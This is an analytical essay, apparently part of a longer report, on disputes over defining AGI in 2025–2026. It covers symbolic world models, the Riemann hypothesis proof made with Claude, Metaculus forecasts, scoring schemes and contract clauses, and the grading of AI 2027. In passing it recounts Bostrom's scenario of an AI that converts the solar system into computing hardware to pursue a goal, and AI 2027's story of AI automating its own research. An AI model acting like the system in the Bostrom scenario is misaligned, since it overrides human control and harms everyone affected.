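A bigger problem is that Forrester defines AGI as acting autonomously across domains, but its first stage, "competent" AGI, works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could reach that stage while being neither general nor autonomous. Forrester also called AGI's arrival "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although its own forecast had allowed for 2026.

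Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped develop a formal definition of AGI but now pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Those tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which most people can't do, so it's reasonable to complain that they require something closer to superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, eight months before Forrester's criteria and 20 months before Astra. Marcus chose the harder of two standards he had endorsed, but he didn't invent it after seeing the results. He thought Astra might be able to do one or two of the ten tasks.

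### Marcus and the symbolic world models

Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and symbols. He also thinks AI needs world models, which are representations of how an environment works. ARC Prize found that Astra did something like this in its notes. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand to record the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, the positions of the controls and the order of its next changes.

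In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and manipulated symbolic world models. He added that his post was "VERY tentative" and that the key question was how robust the ability was.

There is a good case that Marcus's claim was fair, because he had named a specific missing ability in writing before a much better model appeared to have it. In July 2025, his *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* listed a proper way to build symbolic world models "on-the-fly" among the things AI still lacked. He made a similar complaint about language models that December, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Nine months later, ARC Prize reported that Astra could turn unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic world models.

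Some of his opponents had also rejected symbols altogether. In the 2025 essay, he recalls that in 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the symbols of classical AI to the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Anyone who thought symbols had no useful role should have found Astra's notes surprising.

But Marcus had gone further than saying that symbols would be useful. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* described him as believing that GPT models would remain deficient until someone worked out how to add world-modelling. Scott Alexander replied that people may have world models only in the sense that their messy thought patterns, when they work well, approximate a formal one. If Astra learned its shorthand in training, without anyone designing a symbolic component, its success fits Alexander's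 view better than Marcus's. But Marcus complained that outsiders knew little about how Astra worked, so it was too early to say whose view it supported.

ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, though Astra's notes were more precise and held more information. The notes also don't account for all of Astra's success, since its score rose by more than a third of the scale when it could draw on more than its notes. A model that has learned from a lot of code and algebra might be expected to write compact notation whether Marcus's or Alexander's view is right. If so, the notes barely favour either view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, though they are decent evidence against dismissing symbols altogether.

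### What "scaling" and "symbolic" would have had to exclude

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, could claim the same result for the other side. In his 2019 essay *The bitter lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more data and computing power for search and learning keep outperforming attempts to build human knowledge into AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in Nature in November 2025, quotes him as saying that the lesson "still applies to today's AI" and that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted" element is probably a mistake.

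He said this nine months before Astra, so he wasn't judging the model, but it fits his argument well. OpenAI called its training run the company's largest ever, and as far as anyone outside knows, the model devised its own shorthand. Sutton objects to people crafting symbols by hand and Marcus celebrates the use of symbols, so both can count a system that learns to invent its own as a success. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who combines the two approaches in robots, told Nature that she hoped for systems of this kind.

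Both "scaling" and "neurosymbolic AI" can be defined to cover almost anything. In his 2025 essay, Marcus defined scaling narrowly, as adding data and computing power to a model's initial training, but defined neurosymbolic AI broadly enough to include any language model that runs Python code. He also credited reasoning models with borrowing symbolic techniques when they try several solutions and combine the results. Under those definitions, nearly every leading model's success since 2023 counts for the neurosymbolic side. A believer in scaling can claim the same successes by counting anything that uses more computing power as scaling.

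| Feature of Astra | Does it count as scaling? | Does it count as symbolic? |
|---|---|---|
| A record-size training run | Yes | No |
| Long reasoning before a move | Only if scaling includes computing power during use | Partly, by Marcus's 2025 account |
| Notes in its own shorthand | Yes, if it learned this in training | Yes, unless people must build the symbols in |
| Running code in the PRO-LONG harness | Only if a scaled model may use tools | Yes, by Marcus's definition |

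To make the dispute testable, each side would have had to narrow what it counted in its favor. Marcus could have excluded symbols that a network learns to write by itself, and believers in scaling could have excluded tools and hand-written rules in the training data. Marcus might then have forecast: "By the end of 2026, no language model will score above 50% on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness unless its developers have built in a symbolic component." Astra scored 62.7%, so this forecast would have failed, provided that OpenAI disclosed enough to show that it had built in no such component. The forecast was written after Astra's result, and Marcus never agreed to it.

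*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a strictly symbolic program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, and people can read every step. It scored 13.33% on a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, for $0.000035 per task. Combined with a leading neural system, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger report is better than either scored alone. That result is much weaker than Astra's, but it supports Marcus's original proposal more directly because the researchers know which part is symbolic and can remove it.

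### From "general intelligence" to "superintelligence"

By late September public figures were using "superintelligence" in the same way, a word that usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. On 29 September Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to Infobae, the order's stated reason was that current systems do much more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence. Officials had until 28 November to propose a definition for a new law.

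In the meantime, the order gave "superintelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This definition includes email spam filters. The order therefore made the term "superintelligence" official without making any claim that could turn out to be false. The next day Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

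The next claim followed a real breakthrough. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* includes the post and a longer one by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who took the proof as a sign that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts. As El Cronista (2026) notes, Musk didn't say which model he meant or offer specific evidence, though he was replying to a post about the hypothesis.

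Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied the same day that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He objected that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, which would need no human driver in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He also said that robots couldn't match an untrained eight-year-old.

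His comparison is uneven, since few people would trust a teenager with 20 hours' practice to drive in all conditions. Other users pointed out that the teenager also had 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis were already carrying passengers. But a system could outdo every mathematician and still be unable to drive, and neither Musk nor LeCun denied this. They disagreed about whether such a system counts as general intelligence, and neither defined the term.

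### The proof behind Musk's claim

The proof itself is on much firmer ground than the word. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

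- The formal statement, which experts had vetted, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separate proof checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

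Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof in the usual sense. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, and its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but the communities' statement covers only the classical hypothesis. Mathematicians were still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI.

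The proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. He used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders couldn't test the same model on other problems. The checking may also be relevant to the argument about symbols. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Claude, which is statistical, with Lean's checker, which follows strict logical rules. Marcus could count the combination as neurosymbolic by the definition in his 2025 essay.

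Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives two opposed interpretations of the proof. The proof may be a sign that AI is very close to superintelligence, or the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both interpretations are consistent with everything in the certificate.

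Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The best-known early example is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom's scenario concerns what a very powerful system might do to achieve a harmless-sounding goal. It doesn't imply that only a system that powerful could find a proof, and Claude evidently needed far less hardware than the AI in the scenario used.

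## Attempts to define general AI by tests, scores and contracts

People argued about Astra without an agreed definition of AGI, but several detailed ones already existed. Since 2020, forecasters had been predicting when a "weakly general" AI system would pass four tests. In 2025, researchers published a way to score AI systems from 0 to 100%. OpenAI and Microsoft had also written AGI into a contract, and a lot of money could depend on it.

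### Four tests on Metaculus

Users of the website Metaculus publish probability forecasts and earn points for accuracy. One of its best-known questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a "single unified software system" to pass four tests that are supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

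| Requirement | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed, and the contest no longer runs |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set, such as Winogrande | Almost certainly met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score met, but outsiders can't check the training data |
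| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn the Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| Unity | Explain its exam answers, or report its progress in the game | Plausible, but untested together with the rest |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind, last held in 2019. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to play a character. Whether that result would have won the Loebner silver prize is debatable. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the silver prize test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can also unmask most commercial chatbots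 by asking for something their makers trained them to refuse.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, just short of the threshold, and much stronger models have followed.

The SAT is an American university entrance exam. A mathematics score of 600 was at the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4. But training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and companies rarely disclose enough about their data for anyone to check. The ten-exam limit was meant to exclude memorised answers, but it may also prevent anyone from proving that a capable system qualifies.

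Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because a player can go a long time without scoring a point. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the Metaculus question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 both showed surprising generality, but complains that this game has kept it open. A trader on the betting site Manifold bet no on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Even the word "learn" is unclear, since a language model may already have read a description of all 24 rooms.

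The unity requirement excludes a set of separate programs packaged together. It is less obvious whether the requirement excludes a chatbot that writes and runs its own game-playing program.

The question can also resolve more easily, because the rules accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can do all this. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" wouldn't count, since he didn't mention these tests. The question was still open on 26 October 2026.

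### Why the expected date moved

The community's median forecast, the date by which forecasters as a group give general AI a 50% chance of arriving, moved back and forth over 14 months.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | January 2026 to July 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Not shown |
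| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | Not shown |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Models improved a good deal between August 2025 and July 2026, yet the median forecast date shifted later by 16 months. The passing of time can explain the whole shift, though a sceptic could cite it as evidence that forecasters were losing confidence.

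In August 2025 the forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. Once that day had passed without a qualifying system, the other 75% was all that remained. The new median is the date that splits the remainder in half, which in the original forecast was at

25% + 75% / 2 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the old median (50%) and the upper quartile (75%), which was 5 June 2030. A straight line between those two dates gives November 2028. The true figure is probably somewhat earlier, because long-range forecasts tend to put less probability on each successive year. Someone who had learned only that no system had qualified by January should therefore have moved their median to some time in 2028.

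By late July 2026 more dates had passed, and the same method gives mid-2029. The community's median was earlier, at August 2028, so forecasters had if anything become more optimistic about the time left. This rough calculation treats 1,700 people as one forecaster, but it shows that a later date needn't mean less confidence in AI.

The other movements are harder to explain. On 20 October 2025, Metaculus' stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had the forecast date for weak AGI listed beside it. By 30 October, the date on the weak question's own page was five months later. The passage of ten days can't alone account for that shift. Karpathy's interview about the "decade of agents" appeared that month, but any link to it is conjecture. Users could vote for the "key factors" behind the forecast, but 22 of them voted for a joke about an AI enrolling at an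 arts university in Vienna, and only one voted for reliable long chains of agent actions.

By 26 October 2026, according to Metaculus, the median was nearly a year earlier than in July. Astra's release is an obvious possible cause, but again there is no direct evidence. The forecast also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated old predictions. Others may have thought an existing system would later be judged to qualify, since the official date is when the system and its abilities first became public, not when it is judged. This rule also slightly weakens the calculation above, because a past date can still turn out to be the official one.

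### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how close an AI system is to AGI, which it defines as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. They adapt the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and test AI systems with tasks like those that psychologists give people.

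| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

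Both camps can find support in this table. Believers can point out that the overall score more than doubled in 29 months, and that at the same rate it would rise another 43 points by about the start of 2029. Sceptics can point out that the score for storing memories stayed at zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition and say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can assess a system by hand and use better tests as they appear. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors might give the same model different scores.

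It is also unclear how later models would score. There doesn't seem to be a published score for Astra, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original paper's scores. When Marcus and Jensen Huang disagreed about Astra in September 2026, a score based on a definition Marcus had co-written would at least have narrowed the argument.

### Objections to the weights

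Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally because this lets a high score in one make up for the lack of another. An AI that scored 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would still get nine points for speed, even though it couldn't remember anything new. He notes that many current models have this problem and imitate memory by rereading long transcripts or looking things up.

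The total score also depends on how the abilities are grouped. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, and GPT-5 scores only 8 of their 30 points. Combining those three into one, and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 65%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

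Here, s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores as percentages, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in the version he used, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

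His method makes the bottleneck visible, but small changes in the inputs can change the scores a lot. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a number 100 times as large (and still tiny) would have given about 25%. The method is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati simulates a model he labels "GPT-6?", which is GPT-5 with its memory storage raised from 0 to 30% and is unrelated to Astra. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but by his formula the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

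Fourati supports his lower score by comparing it with the similar scores of 10 to 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2. The similarity may be a coincidence, and it depends on a test that AI systems have since largely mastered. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96%.

None of these objections affects whether a system counts as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks for every ability, whatever the weights. The weights affect only claims such as "more than halfway to AGI". But 100% is a demanding standard, since a well-educated adult who has forgotten calculus or can't keep a beat would presumably miss it.

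### AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to define AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to.

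Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, while a brilliant system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The word "could" also makes the threshold less exact than it looks, since someone has to estimate future profits.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or specify which definition of AGI they would use. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms so that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Going by the published terms,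 Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" five months later didn't change what OpenAI owed.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, suggests asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check this and who can change the definition. A definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. The profit threshold did badly on these questions because both companies had money at stake, they agreed on it privately, and OpenAI could make the declaration. The panel was an improvement, but outsiders still couldn't see the standard it would apply.

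### Annulled questions and resolution councils

Forecasting platforms have a similar problem when events don't fit a question's wording. They can annul the question, so that nobody's forecast counts, or have people decide the answer. Metaculus uses the term "resolution council" for a person or group appointed in advance to make that decision.

Annulment isn't rare, even for carefully written questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8%, though they don't give a source. Their system of AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases and hurricanes. A human expert checked 100 of these and found that three needed annulling, one because a government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named sources didn't publish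 the required figures.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% for their own questions. They conclude that the system writes unambiguous questions more reliably than Metaculus, but their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be due to chance. Questions due within three months are probably also easier to write than ones about AGI, which may stay open for decades while tests and companies disappear.

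The paper doesn't report how often people contest a result. The nearest figure is for disagreement among three AI agents, which resolved all the questions independently and failed to agree on 131 of them, or 8.7%. Only five questions were annulled, all by a fourth agent that acted as a tiebreaker.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies under the weak-AGI question, a council made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith" decides by majority vote. Suppose a chatbot passes the other tests but explores only 23 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. It fails under the question's wording, but two members might feel that it has shown what the question was meant to find out. The rules don't specify whether the council should follow the wording or the purpose. Having a council makes an answer much more likely, but forecasters then have to predict what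 its members will think as well as what AI will do.

### Strict tests and what people meant

A stricter test makes it harder to dispute whether a system has passed, but people can then more easily question whether passing matters. Exploring exactly 24 rooms is a clear threshold, but hardly anyone would change their view of AI because a system had reached it. The standard "as capable as a well-educated person" is much closer to what people care about, but they can disagree about whether any given system meets it.

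Adding requirements to a definition of general AI helps exclude systems that aren't general, but it also excludes some that are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general system has a 90% chance of meeting each of four requirements and being able to prove it. If these chances are independent, its chance of meeting all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About a third of general systems would fail, perhaps because of a rule about training data or because no one had run the Atari test.

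Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general" AI system. The requirements include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can use images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus rules. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was February 2033, more than four years after the date for weak AGI.

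Some people expect even that question to be too easy. In Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that finally passes won't be general enough for the market's creator to feel comfortable calling it AGI. The market is tiny, and its outcome depends on one person's feelings, but it shows how people can accept a test and plan to reject its result.

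Questions about announcements are the easiest to resolve. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. Hardly anyone could dispute that answer, but it covers only what OpenAI said publicly and doesn't measure GPT-5's abilities.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People who understand them keep disagreeing about how to apply them, because the concepts combine description with a value judgement. Calling a country a democracy is usually praise, so people with different political values emphasise different features, such as elections or equality. More facts about the country won't necessarily resolve their disagreement.

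Aguilera Briones finds several of the same features in "general intelligence". Calling a system generally intelligent credits it with an achievement, the concept has many parts, people revise it as new cases appear, and rival groups know that others use it differently. Gallie also required rival groups to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. Humans are an obvious candidate, but people disagree about which human abilities matter most.

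Aguilera Briones uses the example of the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim would hold under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a ladder of ability levels, human intelligence tests or how efficiently a system learns. Under an economic definition, it couldn't be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Working alone, Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

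Some of those verdicts could now be different. The verdict on learning efficiency relied partly on the best 2025 contest entry scoring only 24% on ARC's private puzzles. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 has weakened that argument, though ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. Evidence can therefore change whether a system counts as AGI under a particular definition, even if it can't settle which definition to use. This seems like the most plausible version of Gallie's point about AGI.

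Definitions affect forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The two milestones sound almost equivalent, because both questions were about what machines could feasibly do, not what companies would adopt. Asking about whole occupations instead of tasks seems to have made a large difference.

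But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition of AGI, so agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute. This finding deserves some caution because language models drafted most of their report, though people directed, checked and revised it. It is consistent with Karpathy and Mowshowitz's disagreement over how long useful agents would take.

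They propose following several imperfect indicators instead of one definitive measure. These could include the length of tasks that AI agents complete alone, scores on private tests, and researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. Planners would also decide in advance which results should make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Someone could forecast such a result even if they think the term "AGI" is meaningless or that AGI has already arrived.

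This approach avoids the argument over the word, but the details need just as much care. If nobody fixes the list of indicators in advance, believers can cite whichever rose fastest and sceptics can cite whichever didn't move. The indicators can also be vague. Another trigger suggested in the report is AI "substantially" automating more than 50% of AI research. This has the same problem as Amodei's 90% of code, because it doesn't specify which research counts or how to measure half of it.

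## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts set against events

In April 2025, two groups published opposite accounts of AI's future within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027* is a story with many dates and numbers, in which AI outperforms people at everything by the end of 2027. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and gives almost no dates. By mid-2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, and Narayanan was calling his framework "very consistent with the evidence".

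### What the two texts predicted

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in hand-picked examples but unreliable in practice. By early 2026, OpenBrain uses AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. In mid-2026, China starts to nationalise its AI research. By the end of that year, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30%, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington. In 2027, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and a rapid "takeoff" to superintelligence follows.

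A story with this many details is unlikely to come true as a whole, even if each part is plausible. In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thought it valuable to work out specific hypotheses anyway. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way and that Kokotajlo conceded this.

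That contrast fits the thesis of "AI as Normal Technology", which distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products, getting people to adopt them, and the spread of adoption through society. The paper predicts that the later stages will take decades however fast the methods improve, because organisations change slowly and mistakes in fields such as medicine can do serious harm. Electric generators had been around for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor call their account the "median outcome", but they didn't try to put probabilities on it.

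Two predictions in "AI as Normal Technology" are more specific. The paper predicts that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. It sets no deadline or margin for either prediction, and acknowledges that making them precise would take some care.

### How to calculate a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 the following February, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each of 15 measurable predictions, they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means equally fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. Where both have reached the same level, the pace is

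pace = time the scenario took / time the world took

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the forecast missed its deadline and the pace was about a third of what it predicted (2/6, or 0.33). Counting from the start of April to the end of June would make the predicted period three months and the pace 0.5, so a few weeks matter a lot over such a short span.

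Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. Faults in the test may explain part of the shortfall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, an audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, so a model could have scored 85% only by passing some of the faulty checks.

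OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58 to 66%, or "roughly 65%". Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. Their choice seems reasonable, and it lowered their score.

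They then used the pace to adjust the takeoff date. The start of 2027 was 21 months from April 2025, and the end was 33 months away. At a pace of 65%, those become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A pace of 75% would give August 2027 to December 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Problems with the grading

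This method treats a failed prediction as a delayed one, which assumes that events are following the scenario, only more slowly. If AI is developing differently, dividing by 0.65 gives a date for something that may never happen. The boldest claim in *AI 2027* is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and OpenAI's valuation in 2025 is hardly evidence about that. Lifland and Kokotajlo include a step for checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they don't specify what would count. They also expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

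The measured pace of progress also depends on which version of the AI 2027 forecast is used. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the original graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model. The same test results therefore put AI well behind schedule or slightly ahead. For the end of 2026, the central trajectory implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, while one from the newer model implies about a year. METR's tasks can't reliably measure even the three-week horizon.

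AI Futures Project's figures for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software, have a different problem. METR's trial with experienced developers led the group to lower its estimate for early 2025. The group told a reader that this left its estimate for late 2025 about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift could have grown all year and still scored badly, because the original starting estimate was too high.

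Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of all the quantitative predictions and results, so anyone can redo the calculation. They had more room to be generous with the descriptive predictions, which can't be scored by pace. They judged the passage about coding agents that take instructions through Slack or Teams "fairly accurate" because "the spirit of the prediction is correct", although they doubted that people had used those apps much for this. They also admitted that the race between companies was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine, and that one correct prediction had been easy because it was already true at publication.

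A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can grade claims about alignment (whether an AI system behaves as its makers intend) as strictly as test scores. Some of *AI 2027*'s accurate descriptions would also suit a sceptic equally well. It described the agents of 2025 as "in practice unreliable", which is almost what Marcus predicted for the same year, so its accuracy on that point is no reason to prefer it to his view.

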